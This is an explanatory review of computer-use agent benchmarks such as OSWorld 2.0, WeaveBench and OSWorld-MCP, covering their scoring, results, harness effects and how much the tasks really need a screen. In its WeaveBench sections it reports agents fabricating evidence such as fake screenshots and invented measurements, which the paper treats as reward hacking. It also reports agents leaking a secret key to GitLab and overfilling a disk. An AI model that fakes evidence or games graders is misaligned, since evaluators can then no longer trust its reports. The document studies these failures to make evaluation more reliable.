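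The survey covers research from 2018 to 2024, and later results support only half of its advice. Sager and colleagues predicted that workarounds such as drawing numbered labels on screenshots would matter less as vision models improved. Accessibility data, at least, has nearly disappeared from the top of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard. In the copy that Yutori published in August 2026, the best entry that uses the accessibility tree scores 47.3%, far below the screenshot agents. The advice about low-level control looks weaker, because the leading entry on that leaderboard also runs code, and Webwright's scripts beat clicking by 27 points on long web tasks.

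Sager and colleagues addressed their advice to people who build agents, but they also made two criticisms of benchmarks that apply fairly well to the defenders' own tests. The tasks were too simple, and most research assumed that nothing on the computer changes between one action and the next, although real users receive new emails while they work.

### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released on 26 June 2026, addresses both complaints. Yu Su was one of its advisers. Xing Han Lù, the lead author of the paper urging developers to build the web for agents, also contributed, so a researcher can evidently dislike how agents use websites and still want to measure it.

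OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows, and 69.6% of them take a skilled person more than an hour. XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI contrast it with Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, where only 34% of the public tasks list graphical software as the main tool. They write that OSWorld 2.0 "makes GUI-based operation itself the central object of evaluation", but the agents still did much of the work in code.

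Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and practice with the software, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work. The team also tried having a language model propose tasks, but the proposals tended to combine unrelated operations and use unrealistic files. A coding agent then wrote tests for the scoring, and two people worked through each task from start to finish. Several leading agents also attempted each task to expose flaws the annotators had missed.

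#### What a workflow involves

One task is to submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned reimbursement portal. It goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads a PDF guide that explains the account codes and which documents to upload.
2. It finds receipts and electronic tickets in the user's email and matches them to charges on a bank website.
3. It looks up the user's employee details in an earlier expense report, since the instructions don't include them.
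4. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain.
5. It notices an inconsistency that it can't resolve from the documents and asks the user about it.
6. It fills in the form, attaches the evidence, reviews everything and submits the claim.

The team hosts 31 web services itself, including the email, bank and expense sites. Most imitate well-known products under invented names. MailHub stands in for Gmail, for example, so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real Gmail. Before each task, the harness loads each service with prepared messages, accounts and records, and afterwards the verifier reads the final data. As with WebArena's self-hosted sites, this makes runs repeatable but somewhat less realistic. Sixty-two of the tasks require Chrome. Others use desktop programs for video editing, engineering design, music notation and medical imaging.

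Ten tasks change while the agent is working. In one, a manager posts budget rules for a purchase order in a team chat. Later messages make an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. An agent that read the chat only at the start would fill in the form incorrectly.

In six tasks, the agent has to realize that it should ask for help. In one, an application for a US visa document includes a financial certificate showing $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. A language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts, so the agent can get the missing evidence if it asks. Another six tasks have moving elements like the pop-up. The team concedes that some of these are impossible for agents that see only occasional screenshots, so they test harness design as much as models.

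#### How the scoring works

Tasks average 27.25 checkpoints each. The verifier applies these to the final state of the computer, so the order of the agent's actions doesn't matter. According to Epoch AI, the two headline scores are the completion rate, or binary score, which counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score, which averages the share of checkpoints the agent satisfies. Programs do most of the checking. Language models judge matters such as whether an email suits its purpose, and these judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

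The two scores together also reveal how close the agent comes on the tasks it doesn't finish. If *B* is the completion rate, *P* the partial score and *q* the average credit on unfinished tasks, then

*P* = *B* + (1 − *B*)*q*.

At launch, the best agent completed 20.6% of the workflows and averaged 54.8% of the credit across all of them. On the workflows it failed to complete, it averaged about 43% of the credit.

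A loose checkpoint could reward a wrong answer. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the verifier checks only the stops, a driving route would pass. The team looked for such loopholes, including ways to earn credit by tampering with files or browser storage, and for checks that would reject a correct answer over harmless formatting. Eight separate safety checks test for damage done during the task. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab with a secret key still in its files. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway.

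#### Results at launch

All the agents received screenshots and had up to 500 steps per task. Some could send several actions in one step ("batched" in the table).

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
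| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |

Models that scored close together on OSWorld-Verified were further apart on OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and MiniMax M3 scores 75.2%, but Opus completed more than four times as many tasks as MiniMax M3 on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none that take longer than 163 minutes.

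XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI say that the agents mostly failed by losing track of information, and rarely because they couldn't click or write code. If that is right, the benchmark partly answers the confounding objection, because a low score no longer mainly reflects inaccurate clicking. But an agent that forgets a budget rule would presumably forget it when working through an API as well, so it isn't obvious that the screen adds much to what many of these tasks measure. The clearest exceptions are tasks that depend on sight, like adjusting a layout or editing a video. About 42% of the workflows are tagged "visual-spatial precision", although an agent can do some of that work with a script.

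#### Scores since then

The launch figures went out of date within weeks. As of December 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard, completing 44.3% of the tasks with a partial score of 77.7%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is second, with 39.3% and 69.6%. By the formula above, Opus 5 earns about 60% of the credit on tasks it doesn't finish. Its mistakes must cluster in particular workflows, because if it passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 77.7% of the time, it would complete about one task in a thousand.

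These numbers are less exact than they look. A second entry for Opus 5 on the board, with the same effort and tool settings, scores just 31.4%. The 44.33% score cannot come from a single run on all 108 tasks, since 47 completed tasks would give 43.5% and 48 would give 44.4%. The entry presumably combines several runs or leaves some tasks out. Even a single run on all the tasks would have a sampling error of about five percentage points at this level, so the board is better at showing overall progress than at ranking entries with similar scores.

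The newest models don't appear there, and their developers report results on different versions of the test. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which combines official and company figures up to 3 September, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with a partial score of 77.9%. OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its report on that model. OpenAI uses a subset of the test that works without internet access, and it gives Opus 5 a partial score of 70.2% on that subset, compared with 77.7% on the official board.

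Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, moves on to a revised benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, again without internet access. The partial scores are much higher:

| Model | Partial score, OSWorld 2.1 offline |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Better models don't explain all of the increase, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 72.6% on OpenAI's version two months earlier. Scores that include partial credit also don't show how many workflows an agent finishes. If Fable 5.2 earned 60% of the credit on its unfinished tasks, as Opus 5 did, it would have completed about 73% of all tasks. If it earned 75%, it would have completed about 57%. Both figures are far above June's 20.6%, and the benchmark may not stay difficult for much longer.

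### Separate classes for screen-only agents

An easier response to the critics is to keep the tasks and rank different kinds of agents separately. The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard records whether each entry reads the accessibility tree, runs code as an action, or makes several attempts and picks one. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard has a class called "Foundation E2E GUI" for models that work without code or accessibility data. Claude Fable 5 leads that class, about four points behind the best agent of any kind.

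The two agents differ in other ways, so those four points can't be credited to code alone. Results with the same model are more informative, though still mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% in the screen-only class and 81.5% with a harness from the company Pointer that adds code. With Claude Opus 4.5, one harness without code reaches 67.1%, while two that use code reach 66.0% and 76.3%. The quality of the harness seems to matter at least as much as whether it can run code. Making ten attempts at each task and selecting one raises the score of the 66.0% harness to 72.6%.

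The classes make it clearer what help an agent had, which matters when comparing models. But an agent in the screen-only class may not have relied on the GUI, because it can still use a terminal window.

### Testing the click on its own

Grounding tests such as PointerBench address the confounding objection more directly by measuring aim separately from other abilities. ScreenSpot-Pro, which Kaixin Li and colleagues published in 2025, measures aim in professional software at high resolution, where a window can contain many small controls.

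OpenAI reports a ScreenSpot-Pro score of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most clicks in ordinary work are probably easier than the ones in the test, so Astra's success rate per click there is likely higher than 92.7%. At 92.7% per click, and with no recovery from misses, it would finish a 30-click task only about once in ten attempts.

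The scores are more useful alongside results on whole tasks. From Sol to Astra, the share of targets missed on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%, while the share of credit lost on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 fell by about a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. Many other things changed between the two models, but this is roughly what one would expect if missed clicks now account for only a small part of the lost credit.

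## The case for letting agents choose, and the benchmarks that mix interfaces

Ranking screen-only agents separately makes comparisons fairer, but it means deciding how an agent must work before anyone has seen the task. A third group of researchers would let the agent decide. They point out that agents in use today often have a screen, a terminal and a set of tools in the same session. They would test the agent with all of these, treat choosing between them as part of the skill, and judge what it produces. With an expense claim, for example, the agent might search the bank transactions by command and then fill in the reimbursement portal by clicking.

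The appeal to real products is slightly overstated. Two of the benchmarks below use Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both began as command-line tools, and the researchers added their own screen tools before testing them.

### When to click and when to call

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, compare the two ways of working and advise developers on when to use each. Their criteria come down to eight situations:

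| Situation | Recommended route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software has a stable, well-documented API | API | Calls are fast and reliable |
| Speed matters most | API | One call replaces many actions |
| Access needs tight control | API | The agent can use only the functions on offer |
| The software is old or proprietary | GUI | Nobody has to build a new connection |
| The task is to check what appears on screen | GUI | The agent sees the actual text and layout |
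| The work is visual, such as drawing or animation | GUI | The agent can manipulate objects directly |
| An API covers only part of the task | Both | The GUI fills the gaps |
| APIs may appear later | Both | Steps can move from the screen to the API |

Their example of a mixed workflow is a bank that automates loan approvals. The system gets an applicant's credit score through a secure API, then updates the customer database by clicking, because the database has no suitable API. UFO, an agent for Windows, likewise calls an application's API where one exists and otherwise uses the graphical interface.

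Zhang and colleagues report no experiments, and some of the situations in their table overlap. An old accounting program that needs tight control, for example, fits two rows that give opposite advice. The table is also better suited to a developer who knows the software and chooses an interface in advance than to an agent in the middle of a task. The agent often can't tell whether an API covers the function it needs until it has tried, so a test of how well agents choose between interfaces has to include some of that uncertainty.

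### Commands and clicks in one agent

Agents that can use both clicks and terminal commands mix them heavily. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026) trained a model on the two together and counted its actions in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. Commands made up 40.7% of the model's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0. It ran at least one command in 92.0% of tasks on the first and 98.2% on the second. The team says commands were more common on OSWorld 2.0 partly because more of its tasks involve merging files or processing data.

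The split between commands and mouse looks much like the one in Zhang and colleagues' table. The agent used commands to search through documents, convert files, repeat calculations and check that an image had exactly the right dimensions. It used the mouse for video timelines, for moving objects around and for zooming in on small details. In one task it had to pick a photograph from many candidates, so it ran a script that combined them into one sheet, then looked at the sheet and chose.

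In another task, the agent had to score at least 100 in a browser game about a jumping dinosaur, without using the browser's developer tools. The obstacles kept moving while the model was thinking, so it couldn't decide on each jump itself. It wrote a small program that took screenshots, spotted obstacles and pressed the jump key. After some failed attempts, it changed the program to hold the key down until the dinosaur had cleared the obstacle. The program identified cacti by their dark pixels, which stopped working when the game switched to night colours. The agent noticed this in the screenshots and made the program compare each shape with its background instead. The final version scored 156. Zhang and colleagues' table has no row for this approach, because the code was operating the GUI.

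These counts describe how the agent works, but they don't show that the commands raised its score. Testing that would require comparing it with the same model working without the commands.

### Tests that judge only the result

The least restrictive way to test an agent that can mix interfaces is to give it all of them and check only its final output. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) do this for professional work in *Agents' Last Exam*. With more than 250 experts, they collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, mostly from projects the experts had already completed, and released 150 of them publicly. One example of a suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into a race in another. The agent has to track the animal, cut it out of its background and match the colours.

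Each task runs on a virtual machine with the input files and the relevant software. The agent can run commands, edit files, call APIs and use 14 desktop tools. It saves its work in an output folder, and a scoring program checks it, often against a reference the agent can't see. Most commonly, the work must pass a basic test before it can earn any credit. For example, if the agent plans the path of a cutting machine, it scores zero if there is a collision. Otherwise, the score might depend on how closely the finished surface matches the design.

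At release in June 2026, the best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest.

About a third of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, but most agents wrote scripts instead, and GUI actions made up only a small share of what they did. Sun and colleagues describe this as too little use of the GUI. That criticism is hard to sustain on a test that judges results, because an agent whose script produces the right file has chosen well enough. The failed runs give it more support. When Claude Opus 4.7 lacked specialist knowledge, it tended to improvise a script where a professional would have used dedicated software. A final score doesn't show whether an agent avoided the software for good reason or didn't know how to use it.

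Much of the benchmark also doesn't require using the screen. Agents that work only from a terminal can attempt 105 of the public tasks, so a good overall result is weak evidence that an agent can operate professional software through its graphical interface.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, also lets agents choose how to work. It gives them real freelance projects, about 250 by Sun and colleagues' count, and people judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Clients rarely care how a freelancer made a logo or a floor plan, so the score is easy to interpret as a measure of saleable work, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about whether the agent used a graphical interface.

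### OSWorld-MCP: new tools for old tasks

A more controlled design keeps the tasks fixed and changes the tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds 158 MCP tools to OSWorld, covering seven of its applications. At every step the agent can either call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. Installing an extension in a code editor, for instance, takes at least four GUI actions or one tool call.

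To make the tools, Jia and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model solve OSWorld tasks in code and turned 72 working solutions into tools. They took another 192 from existing MCP servers. Reviewers then removed duplicates and tools that fitted only one task. The remaining tools include 25 distractors, which don't help with any of the tasks. Some of the useful tools still came from solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so they probably suit those tasks better than the tools an ordinary office would have.

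#### The tool invocation rate

The reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the 361 tasks substantially quicker. Jia and colleagues use these labels to calculate a tool invocation rate, a measure of whether the agent knows when to use a tool. If *t* is the number of these 250 tasks that the agent solved with a tool, and *g* is the number of the other 111 that it solved without one, then

rate = (*t* + *g*) / 361.

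Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of any single model, 36.3%, and Jia and colleagues conclude that models use tools too little. But the formula counts a failed task as zero even if the agent chose a sensible channel, so the rate can't exceed the agent's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 43.3% of the tasks, so it made the expected choice in about 84% of those it solved (36.3 / 43.3), which isn't bad. The formula also explains at least part of the correlation that Jia and colleagues found between the rate and accuracy.

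#### Do tools help?

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, tools raised accuracy, especially for models that were poor at using the GUI. With a limit of 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 27.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 40.1% to 43.3%. Claude also needed about 20 steps per task instead of 25. With a limit of 15 steps, o3's accuracy rose from 8.3% to 20.4%.

A long list of tools can hurt performance, though. The harness normally showed the model only the tools relevant to the current application. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all 158, its accuracy with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

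Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, obtained the opposite result with a partly newer set of models. They compared the two conditions on the feasible tasks, leaving out the deliberately impossible ones. All five existing models did worse with tools. Only ToolCUA, which Hu and colleagues had trained for this purpose, did better:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools | Change (points) |
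|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0% | 28.2% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1% | 38.1% | −3.0 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6% | 40.5% | −12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.7% | 43.5% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 48.4% | −13.5 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% | +3.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same with tools in both studies, at 43.3% and 43.5%. Without tools, Jia and colleagues measured 40.1%, and Hu and colleagues 47.7%. Excluding the impossible tasks may account for some of that gap. The harness may account for more, because Jia and colleagues ran every model in a setup from another agent, GUI-Owl, and warned that some models might score differently in OSWorld's own. On the official OSWorld-Verified board, the same model scored 43.9% from screenshots alone, which would leave no benefit from tools. The evidence that tools help a capable model therefore depends on how reliable the screen-only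 score is.

#### Teaching a model to switch

Hu and colleagues think existing models do badly with both channels because they have seen few examples of switching between them. Such examples are expensive to record, so they made their own from recordings of successful GUI work:

1. A language model invented tools that could replace stretches of clicking, and checked each supposed result against the screenshot at the end of that stretch.
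2. The researchers turned some of the tool calls back into clicks and removed those tools from the list, so that the model would learn to fall back on the GUI.
3. The model trained on these mixed examples, with extra practice on the steps where it had to switch.
4. Finally, it practised on live desktop tasks. It earned a reward for finishing, with bonuses for using tools only on tasks that favoured them and for taking fewer steps than its other attempts at the same task.

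ToolCUA started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which solved 28.2% of the tasks when it had tools available, and training raised that to 46.8%. A version trained only on GUI actions reached 42.1%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning to mix GUI actions with tools, which added about five points. Hu and colleagues also designed a more concise format for tool results, which may have contributed to the improvement.

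ToolCUA's results also raise doubts about the tool invocation rate. It solved 45.8% of the tasks labeled as benefiting from a tool, but only 15.1% with a tool. It therefore used no tool in two thirds of its successes, yet it took the fewest steps per task of any model in the comparison. Qwen3.5-397B called almost no tools in the tasks it solved and scored 40.8%, close to the 41.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used tools often. Either the labels overstate how often tools help, or a capable agent can complete most of these tasks well in more than one way.

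### WeaveBench: tasks that need both channels

An agent on OSWorld-MCP can ignore the tools and still pass. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, wanted tasks where that wouldn't work, having found that an agent that couldn't see the screen did about as well on OSWorld as one that could. They accept a task only if it meets three conditions:

- Success requires both GUI work and commands or code in the same run. Li and colleagues list the operations in each task that only one channel can perform. A program's crash record, for example, is available only through commands, while the look of a finished page is available only on screen.
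- An expert's solution goes through several alternating phases of GUI work and commands.
- The work spans several independent applications, and the agent has to carry information between them.

In one task, the agent reads a monitoring dashboard that shows a burst of errors on a website, edits the web server's configuration file, and checks the dashboard again to see whether the errors have stopped. In another, it plays a desktop game to find a fault in the graphics or physics, then fixes the source code.

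The 114 tasks cover eight fields, including document processing, web development and 3D design. Li and colleagues drew them from public material such as bug reports and accounts of past outages. A second person reviewed each task, and the team ran three pilot agents on it to find anything broken or trivial. In the best runs, the median task took 76 tool calls and 16 switches between the GUI and commands.

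#### Scoring and results

An AI judge divides each required deliverable into small claims, such as the number of items in a file or the region highlighted in an image, and looks for evidence of each one. This produces a correctness score, *d*. The judge also rates the run from 0 to 1 on eight dimensions, among them task completion, authenticity of evidence, correct use of tools, and efficiency. Their average is *p*. The score for the task is then

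*s* = min(*p*, *d*),

unless the judge finds strong evidence of a forbidden shortcut, in which case *s* = 0. The agent passes if *s* is at least 0.8. If it works tidily (*p* = 0.9) but its deliverables are only 70% correct, it scores 0.7 and fails. Taking the minimum prevents good conduct from making up for a poor product.

At release in June 2026, the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 41.2% of the tasks. Li and colleagues also compared models in a single open-source harness, OpenClaw, where Opus 4.7 passed 35.1%, GPT-5.5 33.3% and GPT-5.4 22.8%. The two GPT models had almost the same average score, 0.466 and 0.465, so GPT-5.5 did better only in that more of its tasks reached the passing threshold.

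#### Taking one channel away

Li and colleagues reran four models in OpenClaw with either the screen tools or the command-line tools, but not both. No model passed more than 1.8% of the tasks with the screen tools alone, or more than 3.5% with the command-line tools alone. Opus 4.7 passed two tasks with the screen tools, four with the command-line tools and 40 with both. On OSWorld-MCP and on MCPWorld, another mixed benchmark, a second kind of interface had added only three to five points.

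This confirms that the admission rules worked. It can't show how often ordinary work needs both channels, because the tasks were selected for needing both.

The screen-only result is also less informative than it looks. Li and colleagues say those runs failed because screenshots overflowed the model's context before the task was done, so a harness that discarded or summarized old screenshots might have got further. People could presumably do all of this work through the screen, using a terminal window for the commands.

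Agents can also use commands to see and control the screen. GPT-5.5 had a screenshot tool, but it took screenshots by terminal command 2.2 times as often as it used the tool, and it ran commands to control the mouse, keyboard and windows another 521 times. GUI actions made up 33.9% of its actions when classified by the tool it called, but 62.9% when classified by what the action did. The tasks do seem to need both the information a screen shows and the changes commands can make, but an agent can get either in more than one way.

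### Why the judge reads the trajectory

Suppose the dashboard task asks for a screenshot as proof that the errors have stopped. An agent that never repaired the server could write a script that draws a healthy dashboard and submit that image. A judge who sees only the image might accept it, but the trajectory would show that a script drew it.

WeaveBench's judge therefore reads the trajectory and inspects the files, logs and screenshots directly. It checks for nine kinds of shortcut, including fake screenshots, invented measurements and imitations of real services. Li and colleagues told every agent not to fabricate evidence and allowed it to say that it had skipped a deliverable.

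A second judge scored the same runs from the final deliverables alone, without checking for shortcuts. It passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the tasks, while the full judge passed it on 33.3%. Across four GPT models, the full judge's pass rates were 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points lower.

Fabrication probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The full judge also rates efficiency and tool use, so it could fail an honest run that produced good deliverables but worked inefficiently or used tools poorly. The results of other outcome-only tests may also be less inflated. In Agents' Last Exam, many scoring programs compare the work with a hidden reference, and forging a picture does little to help an agent that has to produce a working 3D model.

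Reading trajectories also brings back some of the restrictions that mixed tests were supposed to remove. Li and colleagues classify "CLI bypass of GUI" as a form of reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns the score without doing the task as intended. They recommend that future tests grade the choice of tools against a policy for each task. Such a policy makes sense if the task is meant to check what users will see, but it penalizes an agent for finding a quicker way if the task is just to change a setting. WeaveBench is therefore a good test of coordinating two channels, but it gives agents less freedom to choose between them than Agents' Last Exam does.

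### Which skill failed?

Critics of mixed tests say a low score is hard to diagnose. An agent might fail the dashboard task because it misread the chart, edited the wrong line or forgot to look at the dashboard again, and the pass rate would be the same in each case.

Li and colleagues run into this difficulty in their analysis. In one place they call the GUI the main constraint, on the grounds that every competent model did worst in the two most graphical fields, 3D work and design. But in OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 passed 40.0% of the design tasks, its best result in any field, and Opus 4.7 did worst in data analysis, at 15.4%. Elsewhere they conclude that visual perception is not the bottleneck. The field scores can't settle the question, because each field has only 10 to 18 tasks and a single task changes its score by about six to ten points.

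Running each channel separately works as a remedy when agents can pass a fair number of tasks either way, as on OSWorld-MCP. On WeaveBench, the single-channel scores are too close to zero to show which channel an agent is worse at. The judge's verdicts on individual claims are probably more useful there, since they at least show which part of the work went wrong.

### How much depends on the harness

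The harness matters in any agent benchmark, but a mixed agent relies on it for more: it has to describe two sets of tools, return screenshots as well as text, and keep both in the context. On WeaveBench the same model with the same screen tools could score three times as high in one harness as in another:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
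| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Codex | 13.2% | 35.1% |

Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the rival's. Opus 4.7 was far ahead in Claude Code and far behind in Codex, so a tester who used only one of them could reach either conclusion. In OpenClaw the two models were two tasks apart. Li and colleagues suggest that each model is adapted to particular tool formats, prompts and ways of running the loop.

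Sun and colleagues found that the harness affected scores less on Agents' Last Exam. They estimate that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice between well-built harnesses. GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged only from 19.1% to 24.0% across five such harnesses. The comparison didn't include GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, the kind of mismatch between model and harness that lowered scores the most on WeaveBench.

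People who favour mixed tests can reply that customers use a model and a harness together, so the pair's score is what matters to them. This is reasonable for a company choosing between Claude Code and Codex. The score is less useful for comparing the models themselves, because the best harness for a model can change with the benchmark. Claude Code was the best of four harnesses for Opus 4.7 on WeaveBench, but on Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another company's harness.

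## Whether tests of screen use measure screen use

In OSWorld, agents can often type a command where the designers expected them to click, because the verifier checks only the result. This unintentionally gives agents the choice of interface that mixed benchmarks offer by design. If agents use commands this way a lot, a rising score may reflect better scripting as much as better use of the screen.

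### Epoch AI's audit of OSWorld

Two Epoch AI reviewers tried to work out how much of OSWorld needs the GUI, using a version from after the July 2025 repair. One went through every task and asked whether an agent could do it with only a terminal, whether commands and Python scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether the task had a serious error. The other checked a random sample. Most of their percentages count only the cases where the two agreed.

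About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some of these explicitly call for one, as when a user asks for help to force quit a frozen word processor "from the command line". Others don't specify a method. For example, an agent asked to install an extension in the VS Code editor can do so with a few clicks or a single command.

The designers evidently had the GUI in mind for another 30% of tasks, but scripts can replace much of the work. This is especially common with spreadsheet tasks, such as filling blank cells.

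These figures describe what an agent could do. Epoch AI didn't measure how often agents do it, but it found examples among screen-only agents. Claude Sonnet 4, in a harness without a code tool, installed two Python packages to help it collect contact details from some documents into a spreadsheet.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which is roughly normal for an AI benchmark. The errors can push scores either way:

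- A car rental task gives only the dates, but the verifier also requires pickup and return at noon.
- A user asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%. The verifier accepts any smaller setting, including an unreadable 10%.
- The reference answer to a price calculation is 24.93, while the reviewers got 25.27.
- A user asks what to do about a browser that keeps opening an unwanted page. The natural response is advice, but the agent has to change the settings to pass.

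Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. To check a hotel search on TripAdvisor, for example, the verifier looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible. None of these faults has much to do with using a screen, but they matter more as scores rise. The best screen-only agent now fails only 14% of the tasks, and faulty tasks could account for a good part of those failures.

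### Guessing what the instruction means

Ambiguous instructions also test a skill that the benchmark wasn't designed to measure. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, center and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes form a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or only the top box.

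The two reviewers disagreed about this task. One considered it hopelessly ambiguous, while the other correctly guessed that it meant aligning the text in the top box of each group. They noticed that whoever knew more about the conventions for slides, images or code was less likely to find a task too vague. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how well it knows these conventions.

Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because the students in the original study solved 72%. That limit seems too low, since the students could have guessed correctly on many ambiguous tasks, and a model might guess differently. Guessing well is useful in an assistant because real requests are often vague. But an agent needs the same skill whether it clicks or writes a script, so a good guesser will do better on OSWorld without being better at using a screen.

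### OSWorld without a screen

The strongest evidence comes from an appendix to the WeaveBench paper, in which Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 do the OSWorld tasks in two ways. One agent saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The other worked in the OpenClaw harness and never saw an image of the screen. It used commands and code, and when a task required a browser, it controlled the browser through an automation interface. Both agents had the same model, reasoning effort, virtual machine and task wording, and their prompts differed only in how they described the tools.

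The agent without a screen passed 79.1% of the tasks and made an average of 14.3 calls to the model per task. The agent with a screen passed 77.3% and took an average of 29.0 turns per task.

| Application | Passed without screen | Passed with screen | Steps without screen | Steps with screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 82.6% | 72.7% | 7.0 | 13.8 |
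| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 89.4% | 82.6% | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| VLC (media player) | 76.5% | 70.6% | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Chrome (browser) | 72.5% | 70.2% | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Operating system | 70.8% | 69.6% | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 73.3% | 78.6% | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
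| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The differences between applications are smaller than they look. The agent that can't see led by 15.4 points in GIMP, where one might expect it to struggle, but the percentages match 15 and 11 passes in 26 tasks, a difference of only four. The Thunderbird figures match 11 passes in 15 tasks and 11 in 14, so the two agents probably passed the same number and one run was missing. The overall gap of 1.8 points is six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance.

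The savings in steps are larger and more consistent. The agent without a screen took about a third as many steps on spreadsheets, where one script can change a whole table. It saved few steps in Chrome and almost none in VLC. The two step counts aren't in quite the same unit, so the overall ratio of about two to one is approximate.

The pass rate is also much higher than expected from the audit. Even if the agent passed every task in Epoch AI's two categories, about 45% of the benchmark, it must also have passed more than 60% of the remaining tasks. Either the reviewers underestimated what a 2026 model can do with code, or the new scoring method was less strict than the original.

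#### A model as the judge

For this comparison, Li and colleagues replaced OSWorld's own verifier with GPT-5.5, the same model that did the tasks. It judged whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted, by whatever route. They gave it the official criteria, the full trajectory and the live virtual machine, and required it to find concrete evidence before passing a run. They then checked its reasoning against what the agents' tools had returned. They also looked for faked files and for passes based only on an agent's own report, and found none.

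The judge accepted some office work that the official verifier had missed, and rejected some GIMP edits that the verifier had passed even though the image was unchanged. Applying one standard to both agents makes the comparison fairer. But a judge that accepts any route will favour agents that take unusual ones, and that is partly what the experiment was meant to test.

On the impossible tasks, the judge also sometimes missed refusals visible only on screen, which could lower the score of the agent with a screen. Seven such mistakes among the thirty impossible tasks would explain the whole 1.8-point gap. So the experiment is good evidence that commands can do about as well as a screen, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate.

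#### What half the steps should have bought

The agent without a screen was about as accurate as the other agent in half as many steps, which doesn't fit well with the simple argument that small errors add up. Under that argument's formula, an agent that passes 77.3% of 29-step tasks gets each step right about 99.1% of the time. With the same reliability, it would pass about 88% of 14.3-step tasks, but the agent without a screen passed only 79.1%. To fit the formula, that agent's steps would have to go fatally wrong nearly twice as often as the other agent's, at 1.6% compared with 0.9%.

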